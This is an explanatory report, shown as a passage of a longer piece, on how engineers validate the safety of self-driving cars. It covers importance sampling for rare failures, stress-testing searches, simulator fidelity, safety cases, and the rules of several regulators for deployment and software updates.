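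Suppose a mattress slides off a lorry ahead of a self-driving car once in 10 million miles, and the car crashes half the time. Another vehicle cuts in sharply once every 100 miles, and the car crashes once in 1,000 of these cut-ins. The mattresses cause 0.05 crashes per million miles and the cut-ins cause 10, which is 200 times as many. A search for failures would find the mattress problem almost immediately but might miss the cut-in problem.

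*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk in a single scenario microscopic and the average risk to society macroscopic. To calculate macroscopic risk from microscopic risk, engineers need to know how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

### The importance-sampling estimator

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability *P* is to draw scenarios as often as they occur on the road, run them and count the failures. With *N* runs, the typical relative error is about

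1 / √(*NP*).

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a 10% error requires *NP* = 100, so *N* is 100 million runs. At 47 seconds each, these would take one computer about 150 years. Real crashes may be even rarer. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in a single time step between one in a billion and one in a million.

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. The estimate is

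*P̂* = (1/*N*) × Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*),

where *F* is 1 if the car fails in run *i* and 0 if it does not. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of the run. A scenario that is 1,000 times more common in the simulator than on the road gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose engineers choose *q* so that 1% of runs end in failure, and all failures have about the same weight. Since the true probability is one in a million, that weight has to be 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001. In 10,000 runs, they can expect 100 failures, so the estimate is

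100 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 0.000001.

A hundred failures again give a relative error of about 10%, but with 10,000 times fewer runs, which one computer could finish in five and a half days.

The saving depends on the weights being nearly equal. Suppose 99 of the 100 failures have a weight of 0.00005 and the last has a weight of 0.00505. The estimate is still one in a million, but a single run accounts for about half of it. The 100 failures then give only about as much precision as four equally weighted ones, and the relative error rises to about 50%. Engineers can detect this problem by looking at the weights.

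### A failure that the simulator never produces

A missing type of failure is much harder to notice. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if *q* is above zero wherever the car can fail, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states.

Suppose 60% of the car's failures involve vehicles cutting in and 40% involve pedestrians stepping out from behind vans. Engineers know only about the cut-ins, so they choose a sampling distribution *q* that produces only those. If the true failure probability is one in a million, the estimate settles at 0.6 in a million. More runs make the estimate more precise, but it stays 40% too low.

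Testers could take 10% of the runs from ordinary traffic in case they have overlooked something. This satisfies the condition, because pedestrians can now appear from behind vans. But 10,000 runs would include only 1,000 ordinary ones, and the chance that any of these includes a pedestrian failure is 1,000 × 0.0000004, or one in 2,500. The estimate is now correct on average, but it will almost always be too low, and in the one set of 10,000 runs in 2,500 where the failure occurs, it will be far too high.

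Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, demonstrated this with a mathematical test problem that had three separate failure regions. A standard method, which adjusts *q* step by step towards the failures it has found, tended to miss the third region. In the hardest version of the problem, its average estimate over 50 repetitions was wrong by 24%, but the estimates varied by only about 7%, so their close agreement would have misled an engineer into trusting them. Gao and Karniadakis's method starts with a much wider search and narrows it gradually. Its average error was 8%, although its estimates varied more, by 15%.

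### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling also becomes inefficient in long scenes, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose a simulator alters another driver's behaviour ten times a second for four seconds, and each step multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.5. After 40 steps, most runs have a tiny weight and a few have a very large one. An estimate from these runs is only about as precise as one from 7,500 times fewer equally weighted runs (1.25⁴⁰ ≈ 7,500). If the simulator altered the behaviour at only three dangerous moments, that factor would be about two.

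In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a method in *Nature* called dense reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated vehicles around the tested car to make dangerous manoeuvres. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the researchers kept only the training data from moments that require a reaction, such as another driver running a red light, and removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected.

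Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, later gave a mathematical reason why training only on dangerous moments helps. If only one moment in 10,000 is dangerous and the ordinary ones contribute nothing on average, the ordinary moments add only noise to the estimate of how training should adjust the network. Discarding them reduces the estimate's variance at least 10,000-fold, provided dangerous and ordinary moments suggest adjustments of similar size. However, it is difficult to decide which moments count as dangerous, and the criteria differ from task to task.

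A poster by Henry Liu's group reports that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. Michigan Engineering reports that it cuts test miles by 99.99%, which would reduce 100 million miles to 10,000. The researchers also tested real cars in virtual traffic on an urban and a highway test track. This tests the real brakes, steering and computers, but cameras and lidar can't detect virtual vehicles, so it provides little evidence about perception.

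### Looking for the errors that cause a collision

Other methods keep the traffic the same and change what the planner receives from perception. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program is trained to make the tested car crash by choosing a false position for a nearby vehicle at every step. Large enough errors will make any car crash, so the reward also favors plausible ones. Each error *aₜ* adds log *p*(*aₜ*) to the program's reward, where *p* is the assumed probability of that error. If the run ends without a collision, the program receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

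Warner and colleagues applied this to the lorry's planner in a scenario where a vehicle cuts in ahead of it on a highway. They assumed that position errors follow a bell curve and grow with distance. Along the road, the standard deviation is 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 2 m for a vehicle 50 m away. At that distance, a single 4 m error adds 2 points to the program's penalty, while ten 1 m errors add a total of 1.25. If both cause a crash, the program should select the ten small errors.

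The researchers compared this method with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. A diffusion model starts with random numbers and refines them in steps until they resemble its training examples. Here it produces a series of position errors. A simulator runs each series, and the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together become new training examples. The process then repeats. Both methods first trained on 1,000 runs.

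| Method | Test runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3% | $0.52 |

By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the probability of a collision in a given run is probably below 0.15%. Plain sampling easily found collisions with a simple car-following formula that researchers often use as a test driver, which crashed in 40% of runs. Warner and colleagues therefore doubted whether earlier results with such simple drivers would hold for a commercial planner.

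Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but the 95% is not the lorry's probability of crashing. The collisions resembled one another, and the errors from adaptive stress testing were much less likely under the assumed bell curve than those from the diffusion model. The program even shifted the other vehicle to the right before the collision, although only a shift to the left was necessary. A search that keeps finding one type of failure is useful for repairing that failure but may miss others.

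The diffusion model produced nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the collisions, the lorry could not have avoided the other vehicle even by braking at its limit of 7 m/s². Warner and colleagues classed the other five as planner failures. More accurate perception might prevent the first four, but better planning cannot.

Researchers reduced 300 failures found by adaptive stress testing to three typical patterns of error. These patterns caused collisions again in every scenario the researchers tried, so engineers can use them to check whether a fix has worked.

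### How much of the failure space does a search cover?

A search that finds 1,000 collisions may still have missed the most common kind. To check, researchers need to know what all the failures look like, which usually requires the extensive plain sampling they want to avoid.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did that sampling for a simple simulated junction. The tested car enters from the south, and one other car enters from any of the four sides. The tested car measures the other's position and speed 23 times, with some error each time, and responds only by accelerating or braking. Plain sampling took three weeks on a computer cluster. When both cars came from the south, it needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions, enough to estimate the probability of a collision with a relative error of about 3%.

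They then trained a separate diffusion model for each direction. Unlike Warner and colleagues' model, these models can start from any initial position and speed of the two cars. In the table, coverage measures how much of the variety among the true collisions the model reproduced.

| Other car comes from | Collisions per million runs, plain sampling | Collision rate with the diffusion model | Increase | Coverage |
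|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 147,000 times | 80% |
| West | 22 | 0.94% | 430 times | 43% |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 170 times | 78% |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 6 times | 90% |

The diffusion model's biggest gain came where failures were rarest. There, an older method that assumes the errors follow a single bell curve found no collisions. The older method found more collisions than the diffusion model only for cars coming from the north, where it covered 48% of the variety of failures, compared with 90% for the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues point out that a method can raise its collision rate by repeating the easiest failure.

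Even the diffusion model missed more than half of the variety for cars from the west, and this gap could be detected only by comparison with the 50 million plain runs. At the speed of Warner and colleagues' simulator, 707 million runs would take one computer more than 1,000 years, so engineers testing a commercial planner cannot measure coverage this way.

The junction was also much simpler than real traffic, and Wang and colleagues chose an error level that would produce enough collisions to study. Their collision rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real car would crash.

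### SPHINX: diagnosing a failure before writing the next test

These searches score a run mostly by how close the car came to a collision. But two identical collisions can have different causes. For example, one car may have failed to detect a vehicle, while the other detected it but delayed its response. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the cause first and then create scenarios that target it.

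SPHINX tests driving networks in BeamNG, a simulator that models how vehicles move and deform. It records which parts of the image influenced the network's steering and braking, how uncertain those decisions were, and how abruptly they changed. It combines these measurements into a score and selects the highest-scoring seconds. A vision-language model then labels the behaviour as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and explains what went wrong. A language model turns the explanation into new scenarios, and the driving network trains on them.

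In one scenario, a vehicle approached on the wrong side of the road. The original network kept applying the accelerator until the last of the selected images, when it braked fully. After retraining, it released the accelerator early and braked steadily at about 40% of full force.

Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, which also use language models to write scenarios but rely more on general knowledge of dangerous traffic. They tested four driving networks in five kinds of scenario, including sudden braking and collisions at junctions. The table shows the average share of scenarios that each network completed without breaking a rule or crashing:

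| Driving network | Before retraining | After ChatScene | After LLM-Attacker | After SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

These are large gains, but the test scenarios came from the same three methods being compared, so a network trained on SPHINX's scenarios was tested on similar ones. The same was true of the other two methods, so the comparison is not obviously unfair. However, it does not show how the networks would handle hazards that none of the three methods had produced. Scenarios reconstructed from real crashes would be a better test.

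The explanations also have limited support. When Do and colleagues covered the image regions that SPHINX had marked as important, the steering changed, while covering random regions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the marked regions influenced the steering, but they report it for only one sequence of 13 images. The test also cannot confirm the language model's account of why the car hesitated.

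SPHINX discards scenarios in which background vehicles break traffic rules, so that unavoidable crashes do not count against the car being tested. Applied strictly, this filter would exclude wrong-way drivers, even though they are one of the five test categories. Real drivers break rules, so a simulator that removed every violation would omit many situations a robotaxi has to handle.

### Does the simulator reproduce what perception would report?

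Everything so far assumes that a failure in simulation corresponds to one on the road. For the planner, this depends largely on whether the simulator gives it the same description of the surroundings that the real perception software would have produced. Engineers have four main ways to supply that description:

| Method | Where the planner's information comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
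| Log replay | Perception software processes recorded sensor data | The recording does not react to the car |
| Perception error model | The simulator adds errors to the true positions | The errors may be unlike real ones |
| Rendered sensor data | Perception software processes artificial images and lidar points | The artificial data may look wrong to the software |
| Learned world model | A trained network generates the next images or movements from the car's actions | It may generate rare events incorrectly |

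**Log replay** is the most faithful test of perception, because the sensor data is real. Engineers can run a new version of the software on an old recording and check whether it now detects a box that the old version missed. But the replay becomes unrealistic when the software drives differently from the original driver. For example, a recording might show a car following 20 m behind at 15 m/s. If the tested car now brakes at 6 m/s², the recorded follower stays at 15 m/s and hits it 2.6 seconds later, although a real driver would probably have braked. The camera images also still show the view from the original path.

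**Perception error models** let the car move freely, and they are fast because the simulator needs no images. Warner et al. and Wang et al. both used them. Their weakness is that the results depend on how errors are assumed to be related over time. Suppose a detector misses an object in 1% of measurements. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in 10²⁰, so a simulation would almost never produce this. But if the object is unfamiliar, a detector that missed it once will probably miss it again. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 260. Both models have the same average error rate per measurement, but only the second is likely to make the simulated car hit an undetected object.

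Warner and colleagues treat their bell curve as an upper limit on errors, so they do not need to measure real ones. They argue that a lorry whose sensor errors stay within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a sensible way to write a requirement for the perception team, but it covers only errors in the position of a detected vehicle. It leaves out vehicles that perception never reports, and label changes that erase an object's history, as happened in Tempe.

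Tests that use **rendered sensor data** include the car's perception software. A simulator can draw the scene from a computer model, as a video game does, or rebuild it from real recordings. The rebuilt scene usually looks more realistic, but its quality tends to fall as the car moves away from the recorded path, because the original cameras didn't record every side of each object. The software may detect a simulated pedestrian only because the image has unnaturally sharp edges, or miss one because the image is poorly drawn. Edited photographs, such as those in ExceptionDrive, may cause the same errors.

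**Learned world models** can simulate many ways a scene could continue after the car acts, without engineers having to model each object. Some generate camera images, while others generate only traffic movements. Do and colleagues point out that learned traffic simulators are generally built to produce realistic traffic rather than to expose a particular car's weaknesses, so engineers still need a search method to find situations where the car fails.

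### How large is the gap?

Small differences in perception can change the result of a test. In the example of the fallen box, a half-second delay in reporting the box turned a safe stop into a collision. If a simulator left out that delay, the car would pass the simulated test but hit the box on the road.

The search studies provide little evidence of how common such discrepancies are. Warner and colleagues say they did not explore the difference between simulation and reality, and the tests of Wang and colleagues and of SPHINX took place entirely in simulation. Results also differ between simulators. In the tests of end-to-end networks described earlier, DrivoR did slightly better than WA-JEPA in AlpaSim but clearly worse in HUGSIM. The scenes and scoring differ, so the two results may both be correct. But engineers cannot assume that a ranking will hold on the road if it does not hold in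 another simulator.

Engineers can directly measure how well a simulator matches reality by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track, using dummies instead of people. Suppose they run 100 scenarios, and the simulator predicts 20 failures. On the track, the car fails in 12 of those 20, and also in 4 of the 80 that the simulator rated safe. The eight false alarms waste some engineering time, but the four missed failures are more serious because engineers relying on the simulator alone would not have looked for them.

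Such a comparison works for failures that are fairly common within a scenario, but it cannot confirm a probability of one in a million. Even if all 80 "safe" scenarios had gone well on the track, by the rule of three the failure rate among such scenarios could still be up to nearly 4%. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposed ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

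### Why a generator may be wrong about rare scenes

A world model learns from recordings, so, like a perception system, it has few examples of rare events to learn from. Liu and Feng note that ordinary examples in driving data can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for correcting an imbalance work for ratios below about a thousand to one. A world model may have been trained on millions of examples of cars following each other, but only a handful of mattresses sliding off lorries. In its simulations, a mattress might bounce unrealistically, or vanish after a second because most roads in the training data are clear.

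The recordings are also biased towards situations that ended well. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver usually brakes or the pedestrian steps back, and the fleet records a near miss. A generator trained on these recordings could learn that pedestrians nearly always step back. Suppose one in ten real pedestrians keeps walking, but only one in 50 generated pedestrians does. If the car hits only those who keep walking, the simulated collision rate will be a fifth of the real rate.

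Importance sampling cannot correct this, because its weights use the simulator's own *p*(*x*). It estimates how often the car would crash in the simulated world. With 10,000 well-chosen runs, engineers could estimate that rate to within 10%, but it could still differ from the crash rate on real roads by a factor of five. If the generator instead makes pedestrians more reckless than they are, the car will seem more dangerous than it is, and engineers may make it too cautious.

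Engineers can test the generator on recordings it did not train on, but these also contain few rare events. Robotaxi incidents provide a more demanding test. For example, engineers could recreate in the simulator the closed freeway lane that seven Waymo cars entered on 18 May 2026, and run the software version those cars were using. If the simulated cars stay out of the closed lane, the simulator lacks whatever led the real cars to enter it, and a good result for the repaired software in the same scene would be very little evidence that the repair works.

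## What evidence must a company show before and after deployment?

Companies combine road miles and simulation with other evidence because neither road miles nor simulation alone can prove that a car is safe in rare situations. They usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A small safety case for roadworks

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxis drive into a closed lane at most once for every 10,000 closures they encounter on city streets. The company argues that the car can identify a closure in two ways, from the map and from its own perception, and that the planner keeps the car out of any lane identified as closed.

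| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows 90% of closures before a car arrives | A comparison of the city's closure notices with 2,000 closures that the fleet met | Crews may start early or move the cones |
| Perception detects 99.9% of closures in time | 3,000 recorded closures with no misses | The recordings may show only neat rows of cones |
| The planner stays out of known closures | 100,000 simulated runs | An untested hazard may outweigh the closure in the planner's scoring |

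By the rule of three, 3,000 closures without a miss support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000. The car enters a closed lane only if the map and perception both miss the closure, so the company multiplies their miss rates, one in 10 and one in 1,000, to get one in 10,000.

The claim could still be false even if all of this evidence is accurate. The closures missing from the map are mostly emergencies, such as a burst water main where the crew has put out three cones and parked a van. If the perception system misses 20% of these unmapped closures, the car enters 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all closures, 200 times the claimed rate. The company would not discover this from its 3,000 recordings if it had made them at planned roadworks, where it knew to send its cars. Safety engineers call a doubt like this, which would overturn the argument, a defeater.

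The company can answer this defeater by recording emergency closures and retraining the software. It can also have the car stop and ask a remote worker whenever it detects cones that don't match the map. The company should report any remaining doubt as part of the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safety measures.

One weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer who only checks that each claim has a document attached would probably miss such problems, so a good reviewer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

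The company can also test the claim after deployment. If the fleet meets 20,000 closures a month, the claim allows an average of two entries into closed lanes. Six or more in one month would have a probability below 2% if the claim were true, so the company would then have good reason to reject it, even if nobody had been hurt and the crash statistics looked excellent.

### Harm without a fault

Ordinary fault analysis, which the standard ISO 26262 covers for cars, starts from a malfunction. Engineers ask what happens if a camera loses power or a computer corrupts a number, then add backups and checks. This analysis could easily have missed the danger in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions by design.

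ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide from Newly Possible, summarises SOTIF as covering hazards from "functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse" without a fault. Foreseeable misuse includes watching a film while using driver assistance.

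The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For roadworks, the division might look like this:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A full row of cones in daylight | Toppled cones at night, which the detector often misses |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar barrier that the car would avoid anyway | A closure marked only by slow patrol cars, if nobody has thought of testing it |

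Engineers reduce known hazards by improving the software or by narrowing the ODD, for example by keeping the cars off freeways at night. They look for unknown hazards by driving on real roads and by varying scenarios in simulation. Under ISO 21448, they need evidence that the residual risk is acceptable, but they do not have to find every hazard, which would be impossible.

Engineers can use a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises, and 300 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance is about 30%. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous new kinds of surprises will be, and it depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds.

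### Standards for machine learning

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. Koopman, whose work on edge cases is discussed earlier, led the writing. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. For machine learning, the company has to argue that its training data suits the ODD, that it tested the network on separate data, and that retraining has not introduced new dangers. The company also has to track measurements that would show if a claim were no longer true, such as the monthly count of closed-lane entries.

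ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers have to turn a safety goal for the whole car into requirements for the network, and then into requirements for the data. Suppose the network must detect 99.9% of closures by night as well as by day. If 5% of the 3,000 recorded closures were at night, the company has 150 night recordings. Even if the network detects all of them, they support a detection rate of only 98%. The company then has to collect more night recordings or keep its cars away from roadworks after dark.

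Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

### How safe is safe enough?

A safety case needs a definition of "acceptably safe". One option is to require the cars to be safer than the average driver. Another is to allow no unreasonable risk in any situation, even if the cars are very safe on average. Regulators can also require the cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

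These tests can disagree about the same car. The invented figures below give serious crashes per 100 million miles:

| | Ordinary driving | Beside stopped school buses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 20 | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| Careful and competent driver | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Robotaxi | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The robotaxi is safer than the average driver overall, with 75% fewer serious crashes. But it fails the test of no unreasonable risk because it is ten times as dangerous beside school buses, a foreseeable risk to children that the company could remove. Whether it passes the third test, the comparison with a careful driver, depends on the method. It does better on total crashes but worse on behavior around school buses, where a careful driver stops and waits.

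Supporters of the average-driver test can reply that each 100 million robotaxi miles prevent about 15 serious crashes, so keeping the car off the road would lead to more deaths. This is a strong argument against a total ban, but it does little to justify ignoring the problem with school buses, because the regulator could allow the service but keep it off the roads at school hours until the company fixes the fault. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

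The careful-driver test also has a weakness, because people disagree about what such a driver would do. They could disagree, for example, about whether a careful driver would have passed the school in Santa Monica more slowly than the Waymo car did. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety rules, reports that participants in public workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the driver more exactly, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

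The consultation also explains why the British government has not proposed a numerical target. Early services will be too small to produce enough data, and crash counts become available only after the decision to authorise a car. Fifty cars driving 30,000 miles each in a year would cover 1.5 million miles. Even if they had no serious crashes, the upper bound on their serious-crash rate would be two per million miles, more than nine times the human benchmark in Waymo's American cities.

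### Who checks the evidence?

The table shows the rules as they stood in late 2026. Some of them had not yet taken effect.

| Rules | Who checks before deployment | Tests of rare situations | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The company itself | None required for driving ability | No prior approval, but a recall if there is a safety defect |
| California | The state's DMV | Left largely to the company's safety case | Approval to extend the ODD |
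| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | Simulation, track and road tests, with few fixed pass marks | Approval if the update affects what the authority approved |
| Great Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport | Draft principles cover hazards, roadworks and emergency services | Conditions of authorisation, with details undecided |
| China | Government, with third-party tests | Simulation, track and road tests | Permit for changes to automated driving |

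**The United States** relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard measures how well software drives. If NHTSA checks a vehicle, it does so afterwards. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

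Companies must report serious crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA within five days. A company that finds a safety defect must report it and repair it for free. NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk. This can take a long time. After two years of investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, NHTSA had not made a defect finding. The system's main advantage is speed, since Waymo could build up its record of 271 million miles without waiting for federal approval of its driving. However, the public was exposed to each new fault before any federal official had examined it.

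**California** requires a permit before deployment. Under rules finalized on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply. The minimum is 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's utilities commission, whose requirements are unchanged by the new rules, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

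Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. A car that drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Those miles could also all be routine, so nearly all the evidence about rare situations has to come from the safety case. The value of the safety case depends on how hard the DMV looks for reasons its claims might be wrong.

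The new rules also let police send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law. The DMV's strongest power is over the permit, which lets it restrict a company's cars, as it did with Waymo's on freeways, until the company provides evidence that they are safe.

The United Nations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two versions. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before companies can sell it, as in Europe and Japan. The British government expects it to come into force in early 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous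 Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put it into effect through its own rule-making, so the UN vote did not end self-certification by manufacturers in the United States.

The draft UN rules combine two of the acceptance tests. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as good as a competent and careful human driver. On this reading, the robotaxi in the school-bus example would fail despite its low total.

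A company must have an audited safety management system, a documented way of finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. It must also test its cars in simulation, on a track and on the road, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after deployment. Simulators and other test tools must meet strict criteria for credibility (UN News, 2026). Results from a simulator that leaves out perception delays should therefore be treated as weak evidence, however many runs the company completes.

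According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks. This has an advantage, because a company could tune its software to pass 20 published tests and still fail in a situation they don't cover. But it also leaves more to judgment, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. A short list of compulsory tests, with details that the company doesn't know in advance, would reduce both problems.

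**Great Britain** passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the full system is not yet running. A car will need type approval and then an authorisation confirming that it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The Secretary of State will judge this using a statement of safety principles. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the government consulted on a draft until September 2026 and plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027. In the meantime, companies can run pilots.

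The draft sets the standard as that of a careful and competent driver and describes the behaviour it expects. Cars should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond to instructions from the emergency services, stay in control during unexpected events, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Waymo's cars have failed in situations that several of these principles cover. The principles don't specify how many kinds of roadworks a car must handle, or how rare a hazard a company must test.

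The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework examiners use to assess human drivers. It is a practical way to observe behaviour, but one good result is weaker evidence of competence in a car than in a person. A learner who copes with one set of roadworks will probably recognise another with different barriers, but a neural network may not.

**China** issued a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires simulation, track and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes an inspection that includes a review of the company's safety file and third-party tests. Its author used language models to prepare the guide and warns that it is not authoritative. Systems must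 be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. A separate simulation standard is meant to address risks that road testing cannot fully cover.

China already controls access through permits and pilot programmes. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025. Under Shanghai's rules for testing and trial services, a company must immediately suspend the relevant activity after a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag. It then has 24 hours to report the crash and five days to analyse it. American federal rules require a report but not an automatic suspension.

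A draft of China's national traffic law, published in August, would hold the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations that occur while automated driving is active. A manufacturer that blames something else would have to prove its claim. The draft would also let authorities suspend a risky system.

### When the software changes

In August 2025, Waymo released software that led some of its cars to drive past stopped school buses. No federal rule required NHTSA to approve the release beforehand. Since 2018, California has required approval for changes that extend a permit, such as adding new types of road, but this release changed the software's predictions rather than where the cars could drive.

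In countries that apply the UN's separate rules on software updates, the company must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the company needs approval before releasing the update. The company makes the initial assessment itself, and might have judged new predictions to be a routine improvement.

China's rules are stricter on paper. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes a February 2025 government notice that mainly concerns driver assistance. Under the notice, a company only has to file a record of an update that doesn't change the car's main technical parameters, but it needs a permit for one related to automated driving. In Shanghai, a group of city agencies must approve software updates for cars in "demonstration operation", a stage of trial service. Companies can use a simpler procedure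 for minor updates at earlier stages.

Prior approval would have caught the school-bus fault only if someone had tested the new software with a car waiting at a stopped bus. It can also delay repairs. Waymo took 12 days to install its fix, and a 30-day review beforehand would have left children exposed for another month. Regulators could let companies restrict their cars immediately and give urgent repairs a faster review.

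Regulators also can't retest every software update, so they have to rely heavily on the company's own testing and check whether its process for approving updates is sound. Wang (2025), in *两部门发文加强智能网联汽车产品准入和召回管理*, reports that Chinese companies had notified the market regulator of 4,047 over-the-air updates by the end of 2024, though these covered all kinds of vehicle software and most probably had nothing to do with automated driving.

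That process should identify every claim in the safety case that depends on the changed software. In the roadworks example, a new cone detector mainly affects the claim about perception, so the company can repeat the perception tests and then check that the whole car still behaves correctly. A change to prediction affects far more claims, including those about junctions, lane changes and school buses. If one end-to-end network does nearly all of the driving, retraining it could weaken almost any claim, so the company also has to test the situations it was not trying to improve.
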